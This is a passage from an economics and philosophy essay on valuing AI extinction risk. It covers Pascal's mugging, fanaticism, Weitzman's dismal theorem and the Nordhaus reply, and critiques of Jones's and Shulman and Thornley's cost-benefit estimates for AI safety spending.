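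The paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. The danger might also be greatest while people are first learning to build and control advanced AI, and decline once they succeed. Both possibilities are reasons to expect a lower risk later, but they don't show that it would stay at 0.01% a century or less for thousands of centuries.

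For someone who maximises expected value, however, a small probability of such a safe future is enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a hundred million per century. In that scenario, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 million centuries of human life, so a 1% chance of it is worth 16,000 centuries. The other 99% adds only about a tenth of a century if the simple model holds there. The most optimistic scenario therefore determines the result even if it is very unlikely, so doubts about the length of the future don't settle the matter without some limit on what expected values can justify.

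### Pascal's mugging and the devil's tickets

Bostrom himself published a well-known objection to following expected value in such cases, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. If the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, the mugger can offer two quadrillion happy days, so that the expected reward is two days, more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal names a lower probability, the mugger can make up for it by offering a larger reward.

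Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, raising the offer gains the mugger nothing. A sceptic can say the same about 10^52 future lives, but would have to be extremely confident that the figure is wrong, because Bostrom's cut in risk saves less than one life in expectation only if the chance that the figure is right is below 10^-32.

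*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid such conclusions by changing the decision rule. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks worth making. After 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

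Any theory that ranks these tickets must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough payoff above any sure good. Under a timid theory, at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. An intransitive theory allows *A* to be better than *B* and *B* better than *C* without *A* being better than *C*. If every exchange is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

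Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity. Doing so would be awkward for a government, which might find that each of three laws was worse than one of the others. They argue that the same problem arises for losses. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more years of it. An argument for AI policy has this form if it recommends accepting a large, certain cost to avoid a tiny probability of an astronomical loss.

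### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism, in the philosophical sense used here, is nearly the same as recklessness. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that for any finite value *v* and any probability above zero, there is some finite value *V* large enough that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for certain.

The paper's main example is a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to one will certainly save a life by providing bed nets against malaria. The other charity studies computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the bed nets would save a billion lives. The same is true if the number of future lives is finite but large enough.

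Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but points out that people's intuitions about probability are poor. In one study, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These findings are a good reason to distrust an instinct to ignore a 1% risk, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people should ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100.

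His case rests mainly on what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. One argument, which resembles the devil's tickets, is that they must at some point refuse a vastly larger payoff that is only slightly less likely. Another is that they must either rank two pairs of gambles differently when the pairs differ only in scale, or let arbitrarily small differences in probability decide between options.

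People who reject fanaticism may also have to take account of events they cannot affect. If value has an upper limit, a good deed may matter less when the world already contains a lot of value, including that of lives in ancient Egypt. A legislature considering an AI law would then have reason to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that, in some cases, people who reject fanaticism will refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it whatever they learned about the past. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the Egyptian argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

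Fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, also has serious problems. They show that it conflicts with some very plausible principles that favor an option that is better however things turn out. They also argue that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, which brings back the problems with Pascal's wager.

One way to deal with moral uncertainty is to weight the verdict of each moral theory by how likely the theory is to be true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who does this must act recklessly even if they doubt recklessness is right, as long as they give it any credence. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give an example in which a theory with 1% credence decides whom a firefighting robot tries to save, because it assigns much higher stakes than its rival. They propose choosing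 the action with the highest weighted median score, so that a theory with little credence cannot determine the choice just by assigning very high stakes.

### Remedies

The most direct way to block Bostrom's argument is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that no future can count for more than 100 billion lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-20 is then worth at most a billionth of a life, while lowering it by one percentage point can still be worth up to a billion lives. A limit also keeps the expected value of the St Petersburg game finite, and many economists have favoured one for reasons like this. But it isn't clear where the limit should be. If it were 10^40 lives, the 10^-20 reduction could still be worth 10^20 lives.

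Beckstead and Thomas object to such limits with the example of a rescue scheme that has a 10% chance of operating and saving 1,000 people. An engineer can change it to save 10,000, but it will then malfunction one in every hundred times it operates and save only 999. The change seems clearly worth making. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes in all, the scheme has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if it malfunctions. Someone with a low enough limit on utility has to say that the final scheme is no better than the original, although every step looked like an improvement.

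A limit on how bad an outcome can be is harder to defend than a limit on how good it can be. It may be plausible that a person gains little from another million years of happy life, but Beckstead and Thomas see no reason why further years of misery should matter less after many have already passed.

Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defends this and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who in a 1714 letter suggested treating such probabilities as zero. But any possibility can be divided into more specific ones. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe can be divided by date, cause and sequence of events until each possibility falls below whatever threshold is chosen. Ignoring them all would mean ignoring the entire 10%.

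Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version that ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of probability at each end, using those outcomes only to break ties. This works against Pascal's mugger, whose reward falls in the share set aside. But it doesn't block Bostrom's argument if extinction has a 10% chance and a future of 10^52 lives has a 1% chance. With a threshold of one in a million, both outcomes count, and so does the 10^-20 difference that a policy makes to their probabilities.

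The threshold would block the argument only if it applied to the difference a policy makes to the risk. But then a legislature that considered useful measures one at a time could reject a series of them. A thousand measures that each lowered the risk by one in two million would together lower it by 0.05 percentage points, yet a legislature that ignored differences below one in a million would reject them all.

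Stochastic dominance gives a more gradual boundary. Considered alone, a small chance of saving many lives doesn't dominate the certainty of saving one, because the sure option is more likely to save at least one. But Tarsney argues that people should also consider their uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. Suppose this uncertainty spans about a billion lives. For any total near the middle of that range, saving one life for certain raises the probability that the world reaches that total by roughly one in a billion. A gamble with a 10^-20 chance of success cannot raise it by that much, whatever the prize, so nobody is required to take it. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives can, and it can dominate the sure option if extreme values for the rest of the world are likely enough.

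For Tarsney, then, it is rational either to take the long shot or to decline it, which fits most people's intuitions better than a requirement to do one or the other. But the odds at which declining becomes rational depend on uncertainty about things nobody can affect, much as in the Egyptian case. Someone unsure about 10^30 lives would have to accept much longer odds.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian case

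Defenders of AI safety policy often reply that none of this applies to them, because the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%, and nobody would call it a Pascal's mugging if a doctor recommended treating a disease that had a 10% chance of killing the patient.

That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole subject as Pascalian, but it doesn't justify any particular policy. Pascal's mugging is troubling because handing over the wallet is so unlikely to achieve anything, and a policy can have the same problem however high the total risk is. Tarsney notes that people who want to do good already have to choose between charities that will probably help and projects with only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. For an AI policy, the comparable probability is the amount by which the policy reduces the risk. The licensing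 law in the earlier example lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, so it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction.

A probability of one in 10,000 is still not Pascalian by the standards of ordinary regulation. Airbags lower each American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 70,000, and few people think it irrational to require them. Airbags almost certainly save thousands of people every year, whereas the licensing law would probably save nobody and might save everyone. This difference doesn't change the expected number of deaths, but it may matter to people who are averse to spending money for nothing.

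A practical test of whether an argument is Pascalian is to leave out future generations and see whether the policy is still worth its cost. With the earlier figure of $3,400 trillion for the deaths of all Americans, a $1 billion policy breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Someone who claims a larger reduction can justify the policy by counting only people now alive. If the claimed reduction is 10^-12, the policy prevents an expected loss of only $3,400, and the case for it depends entirely on counting a much larger loss.

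Many proposals are hard to place on either side of that line. An international agreement that governments enforced might lower the risk by whole percentage points, while a reporting rule might lower it by one in a million or not at all. When the effect is that small, it is also hard to know whether a policy reduces the risk or increases it, for example by moving development to less careful companies.

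A high estimate of the total risk makes it easier to believe that a policy could reduce it substantially. But Thorstad's models show that a high estimate can also weaken the argument from future generations, because if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't survive long enough for most of them to live. Campaigners therefore need a reason to think the danger will pass if they appeal to both a high risk and an astronomically large future population, but not if they appeal only to the lives of people now alive.

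## Weitzman's dismal theorem and unlimited willingness to pay

Extreme stakes entered mainstream cost-benefit analysis through the economics of climate change. Economists compare the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions with the damage that warming would do, and express both as changes in consumption, the goods and services people use. Most of their models focused on the most likely amounts of warming. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the least likely amounts could matter more. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which people would pay without limit for a little protection against a very bad future. The result follows from a standard utility function and ordinary statistics, without assuming an infinite loss or an astronomical number of future lives.

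### Utility when consumption is very low

Weitzman compares the present with a future roughly two centuries away. He sets today's consumption per head at 1 and treats future consumption as an uncertain amount *C*. Marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, is *C*^−η, where η is relative risk aversion. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because η is the same for rich and poor. If η is 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth four times as much at half of today's consumption and a million times as much at a thousandth of it. Total utility for η = 2 is −1/*C*, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

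Averaging marginal utility over all the possible futures gives the rate at which people would exchange consumption today for a guaranteed extra unit in the future, leaving aside pure time preference. The usual assumption is that the logarithm of *C* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the average is

exp(−ημ + ½η²*s*²).

Suppose that μ is 0, *s* is 1 and η is 2. The average is then *e*², so people would give up about 7.4 units now for each guaranteed unit later. This amount is finite, but it is high because the assumed spread is very wide, with about one chance in six that consumption falls below 37% of today's level.

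### Learning the spread from limited data

In practice nobody knows *s*. With μ at 0 and η at 2, the formula gives 7.4 if *s* is 1, about 3,000 if it is 2, and about 66 million if it is 3. Analysts therefore have to average these figures, weighting each by how likely they think that value of *s* is.

Weitzman sets the weights using Bayesian statistics. He starts with a prior distribution, which describes beliefs before seeing any data, and revises it as observations arrive. His prior is proportional to *s*^−*k*. After *n* observations, the weight on large values of *s* is proportional to *s*^−(*n*+*k*). With ten observations and *k* equal to 1, doubling a large *s* divides its weight by about 2,000. But doubling *s* from 3 to 6 multiplies the figure being averaged by more than 10^23. The average is therefore infinite, and remains so after any finite number of further observations.

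Combining bell curves of different widths in this way produces a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. With ten observations and a typical spread of 1, the chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level is about 1 in 2,000. The chance that it falls below 0.1% is 23 times smaller, but marginal utility there is 100 times higher. The next tenfold drop makes the probability only 12 times smaller and marginal utility another 100 times higher, so the worse the future, the more it adds to the total. Under the normal distribution, going from 1% to 0.1% makes the probability about 800,000 times smaller, so extreme outcomes soon add almost nothing to the total.

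Weitzman shows that the theorem doesn't depend on the bell curve, because many other distributions also have fat tails when their spread is unknown. He also shows that the average diverges for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays positive as consumption approaches zero.

### Capping the loss

Weitzman assumes a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which people die. This makes the answer finite, so he doesn't conclude that people should give up everything they have. He gives death a utility of zero and ties *D* to λ, the rate at which people trade consumption for small reductions in the risk of catastrophe. He models λ on the value of a statistical life. With η at 2, the utility of surviving on consumption *C* is 1/*D* − 1/*C*. Today's consumption is set to 1, so its utility is 1/*D* − 1. Because marginal utility is also 1 at that level, this utility equals λ, which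 makes *D* equal to 1/(1 + λ).

Estimates of the value of a statistical life suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman presumes that λ is much higher for civilisation as a whole, or for life on Earth, and uses 1,000 as an example. The table shows how much consumption people in the case above would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future, under different caps.

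| λ | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Normal distribution | Student-t, ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.4 | 380 |
| No cap | 0 | 7.4 | ∞ |

Under the normal distribution, an analyst can put the cap almost anywhere without changing the answer much. Widening that distribution to match the variance of the Student-t raises the uncapped figure only to about 12. Under the Student-t, the cap largely determines the answer, and nobody has observed how people would trade consumption against the end of civilisation.

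Once there is a cap, more data makes the result less sensitive to where the cap is set. With a hundred observations instead of ten, the Student-t figure is about 8 for all three caps. The uncapped average is still infinite, but the extremes begin to dominate it only when consumption falls below about 10^−21 of today's level, far less than anyone could live on. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how little people know about the spread. Weitzman argues that they know very little about extreme warming, because nobody has seen the planet respond to such a large and rapid release of greenhouse gases.

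### Nordhaus's critique

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who built some of the climate models that Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A longer version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates the problem with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, they should pay however unlikely the impact is, and Nordhaus considers probabilities of 10^−10, 10^−20 and even 10^−1,000,000. The columnist Ronald Bailey retells the story in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, with a chance of one in 100 billion.

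This objection is decisive against the uncapped version, which has the same fault as Pascal's wager, but it is much weaker once there is a cap. With λ at 1,000, someone who consumes $50,000 a year would pay about half a cent to remove a 10^−10 chance of death.

Nordhaus also asks whether real disasters have fat enough tails. He uses a simpler model in which the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to *c*^*k* (this *k* is unrelated to the one in Weitzman's prior). Expected marginal utility is then finite as long as relative risk aversion is below *k* + 1. Infinite expected marginal utility therefore requires stronger conditions than in Weitzman's model, where the fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption and puts far more probability on consumption near zero.

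To estimate the tail, Nordhaus collected data on ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of *k* ranged from about 4.2 for disasters in general to about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking *k* as 3, he concluded that the theorem applies only if risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

That threshold appears to be one too high. Nordhaus estimated the slope of the cumulative distribution, which already equals *k* + 1, so his estimate of 3 gives a threshold of 3. For the worst disasters the threshold is only about 2.4, and the margin of error includes the value of 2 in Weitzman's examples. The data are therefore weaker evidence against the theorem than Nordhaus suggests. They also come from countries that could trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, which wouldn't be possible in a global collapse.

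The two economists also disagreed about the climate evidence. From 22 studies and a rough allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper limits of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because independent evidence should narrow the range. Using ice-core data, he put an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He argued that the theorem no longer applies if warming has a firm upper bound.

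### Weitzman's reply

*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) answers the first version of that critique. Weitzman accepts that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but argues that the finite number that replaces it may be very large and depends on exactly how the analyst made the change. He also points out that Nordhaus's own models use constant relative risk aversion, with η equal to 2.

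Weitzman's best example is the formula that converts warming into lost consumption. Nordhaus's models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + *aT*²), where *T* is the warming in degrees and *a* is a constant. Weitzman thinks an exponential formula such as exp(−*aT*²) is at least as plausible. If *a* is 0.004, both formulas reduce consumption by about 2.5% at 2.5°C, so evidence from small amounts of warming can't distinguish them. At 20°C the first leaves 38% of consumption and the second 20%. At 30°C they leave 22% and 3%. An analyst who chooses the first because it is familiar makes a large assumption about catastrophic warming without evidence.

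Weitzman then imagines a policymaker who thinks his fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right. He argues that the policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly ignoring a fat tail does much more harm than wrongly assuming one. In the table, an even split with λ at 1,000 gives an average of about 39, five times the thin-tailed figure. That is a good reason for caution if the cap is credible, but without a cap, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the fat-tailed model is right makes the average infinite.

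Nordhaus also objected that climate change is one of many possible catastrophes. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he lists "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots" among them, and says that anyone who accepted the theorem "would probably dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman calls this rhetorical excess. He counts about half a dozen serious candidates, including runaway computer systems, and says that each may deserve its own rough estimate, which is a reasonable answer as long as the estimates are finite.

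Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer than the theorem's reputation suggests. Nordhaus agrees that analysts must take extreme outcomes seriously, and Weitzman says that fat tails favour stronger climate policy but doesn't show how much stronger. In *Climate Change*, an essay adapted from their 2015 book, Wagner and Weitzman treat the problem as risk management and say that cost-benefit analysis is important but may be inadequate on its own.

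### Which assumptions drive the result

The economist Antony Millner (2013) examined existing objections to the theorem in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. One objection is that the theorem concerns only the first unit of consumption saved for the future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption is zero and a 99% chance that it equals today's. If η is 2, the first unit saved has infinite value, but the best amount to save is only about 13% of today's consumption, because saving anything keeps future consumption above zero.

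Millner replies that this works only if savings are certain to survive the catastrophe, which is a strong assumption for climate change. He therefore considers policies that merely make extreme warming less likely. Suppose that the probability density of warming *T* falls in proportion to *T*^−*g* and that consumption falls in proportion to *T*^−γ. Expected utility is then finite only if

*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1).

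One well-known climate model gives a *g* of 2, and Nordhaus's damage formula gives a γ of 2. With these values, expected utility is finite only if relative risk aversion is below 1.5, and Nordhaus uses 2. With a steeper damage formula that Weitzman later proposed, the limit falls to about 1.15. If no feasible policy raises *g* enough to make expected utility finite, it is minus infinity under every feasible policy, so the analysis can't rank them.

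A second group of critics rejects the fat tails. Millner agrees that Weitzman's choice of prior is hard to justify. He suggests that another standard method would give a prior that shrinks exponentially as *s* grows, producing thin tails. The average in the bell-curve example would still be infinite, though, because the weight on *s* would fall like *e*^−*s*, while the figure it multiplies, *e*^(2*s*²), grows faster than the weight shrinks.

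A physical limit on warming looks more promising, but it may not keep expected utility finite. In a simple model that Millner discusses, the warming possible by any given date is bounded, because the climates that eventually warm most also take longest to do so. But consumption might reach zero at a temperature below the bound. Standard damage formulas rule this out, since under them consumption stays above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption, and relative risk aversion is at least 1 at very low consumption, expected utility is again minus infinity.

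The objection Millner finds convincing is to the utility function. Economists chose constant relative risk aversion because it describes ordinary choices well, but those choices provide little evidence about how people value consumption close to zero. Masako Ikefuji and co-authors similarly argue that a model that works well in the middle of its range may fail at the edges, and that people will pay only a finite amount to reduce catastrophic risks. A small change to the function removes the infinity. For example, replacing a marginal utility of 1/*C*² with 1/(*C* + 0.1)² makes little difference at today's consumption but limits marginal utility to 100. Millner finds that a family of such functions gives finite results even with fat tails, and that for plausible values the extremes have little influence on policy.

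The choice of function is still partly ethical. Millner shows that even if every person's utility is bounded, a society that combines their preferences may treat some catastrophes as infinitely bad, because a tiny minority of very risk-averse people can dominate the total. Bounding each person's utility, the remedy that philosophers discuss, may therefore not limit society's loss.

He also notes that the models in this debate implicitly judge a society by its average well-being, which is a poor guide when a catastrophe changes the number of people. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's well-being exceeds a fixed level. People who never live add nothing to the total, and catastrophes count for less than they do in Weitzman's model.

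### Applying the theorem to AI

The theorem requires a continuous range of ever-worse outcomes whose spread is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. Human extinction is a single outcome, so if the loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too, even when people are unsure of the probability. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% can use the average of 10%, and no such average can exceed 100%.

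Weitzman works through a case of this kind, in which a catastrophe that would end all life has a probability of 0.5%. With η at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a risk of *q* is

*q*λ/(1 + *q*λ).

With λ at 1,000 the share is 83%, and with λ at 100 it is 33%. For very small risks the formula gives almost exactly *q*λ, the same as the ordinary calculation with the value of a statistical life. For larger risks, simple multiplication overstates the value, and the formula corrects this. At a λ of 100, the formula values avoiding a 1% risk at half a year's consumption, while simple multiplication gives a full year's.

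The sensitivity to λ does carry over to AI. The licensing law in the earlier example cost more than it was worth when each American life was valued at $10 million. If the loss of civilisation justifies a figure ten times as high, as in Weitzman's example, the benefits are more than eight times the cost. The case for raising λ depends on what people think extinction would destroy beyond the lives of those now alive, so the dispute about future generations becomes a dispute about λ. Any economic model of AI that assigns a utility to extinction includes a value for λ, explicitly or implicitly. An analyst who treats extinction as zero consumption and keeps a utility of −1/*C* is assuming an infinite loss.

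AI might also cause harms short of extinction, from a deep recession to the permanent impoverishment of most people. These harms do form a continuous range, and there are no past observations of advanced AI from which to estimate their spread. The theorem could apply to that part of the risk, with losses capped at the point where people die. If some outcomes are worse than death, as lasting oppression might be, that cap is too low.

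Weitzman thought climate change was more worrying than the other catastrophes on his list, though he described this as perhaps "little more than raw intuition". Part of his case for acting early was specific to the climate. He cited estimates that about 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years, so action taken only after clear signs of disaster could come too late. For AI, the value of waiting depends on whether people would see warning signs in time and could still shut down or restrict the systems that caused them.

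## What ordinary cost-benefit analysis says about AI catastrophe

Several authors have used cost-benefit analysis with finite losses to estimate how much society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. Their estimates range from nothing to most of total consumption. The differences come mainly from assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk and how much a year of life is worth.

### Jones's model

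*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as high, so similar spending on AI safety might be worthwhile. Jones treats the comparison as only suggestive, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

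In the model, people have an income *y*, spend *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consume the rest. A single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period, normally ten years, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as spending rises. If it doesn't happen, people enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V*, discounted by a factor β. They choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*.

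They should keep spending until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption as it does by reducing the risk. In symbols, this first-order condition is

*u*′(*y* − *x*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. Jones rearranges the condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income that people should spend:

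*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a person's remaining life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01 and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. These values give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend at least about that share of their income.

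This quick estimate can never come out at zero, because it multiplies three positive numbers. Holding η constant means assuming that the very first dollars reduce the risk enormously. The full model drops that assumption and uses

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Because the catastrophe is ten years away, when people will have fewer years left to lose, Jones reduces the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

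With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
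| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Catastrophe possible in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe possible in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

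Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the removable share anywhere from none to all. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations with zero spending falls to 12.8%.

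These percentages describe the ranges that Jones chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that a large safety budget is worthwhile. The average is not a recommendation either, because a government that doesn't know which simulation resembles the real world has to pick one budget for all of them, and the best single budget may differ from the average of the best budgets for each.

### Counting ten years of costs

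The yearly figures appear to be much too high, because the model mixes annual and ten-year amounts. Jones calculates that in the baseline case people would give up about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. That reduction is worth about 40% of a year's GDP, roughly a quarter of the cost.

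The mismatch arises because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Lives therefore count for ten times too much relative to the money spent saving them. If both use the same units, the best amount to spend is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP a year. The quick estimate has the same problem. It supports spending 1.8% of one year's income over the whole ten years, or about 0.18% a year.

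With consistent units and the other baseline assumptions, the best level of spending is 1% of GDP a year if the initial risk is about 2.6%, and 15.8% if the risk is 10%. AI Impacts' median of 10% can't be used directly as the initial risk, because it wasn't limited to extinction or to the next ten years. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are presumably too high as well. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most of the scenarios.

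Whether spending on AI safety is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk, so these results don't show that the money is wasted. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, spending 1% of a year's GDP is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.008 percentage points. In the baseline case, it lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. If spending were three times as effective, some of it would be worthwhile even at an initial risk of 1%.

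Nobody has measured this effect. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safety, but Jones had to assume the total risk, the share of it that spending can remove, the date of the catastrophe and the effect of each dollar. His formula also treats the first billion dollars as barely more effective than the hundredth billion, although funders would presumably start with the most promising work. Platypus Economics discloses that Jones wrote the paper before going on leave to Anthropic, which has a direct interest in AI policy.

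### When the best amount is zero

Jones gives an approximate test for when to spend nothing. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* the length of the period in years, and *W* the amount people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The best amount is zero if

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1.

In the baseline case, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, *W* falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero if the risk is 1% but money is only a fifth as effective.

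Counting all ten years of costs removes *T* from the test, which becomes roughly the benefit of the first dollar divided by its cost. By the model's exact formula, the first dollar in the baseline case yields about 42 cents of benefit. For any spending to be worthwhile, the initial risk would have to exceed about 2.4%, compared with about 0.24% in the original calculation.

In either version, a tiny probability doesn't dominate the decision the way it would if the loss were infinite. If the risk is ten times smaller, the first dollar spent on reducing it does a tenth as much good, and below some level of risk, even that dollar isn't worth spending.

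### A package of measures for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should base their catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than on longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. They are not hostile to longtermism, but many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that did accept this could end up imposing extreme costs on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies.

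Shulman and Thornley propose instead that governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. They leave a smaller role for concern about the distant future, arguing that governments should also provide things that mainly help later generations, such as a refuge from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if citizens are willing to pay for them. They expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, which can be true only if the cheaper measures provide most of the reduction.

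"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures for the United States: vaccine research, better protective equipment, a network that monitors water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

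The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley claim that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, its value falls to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

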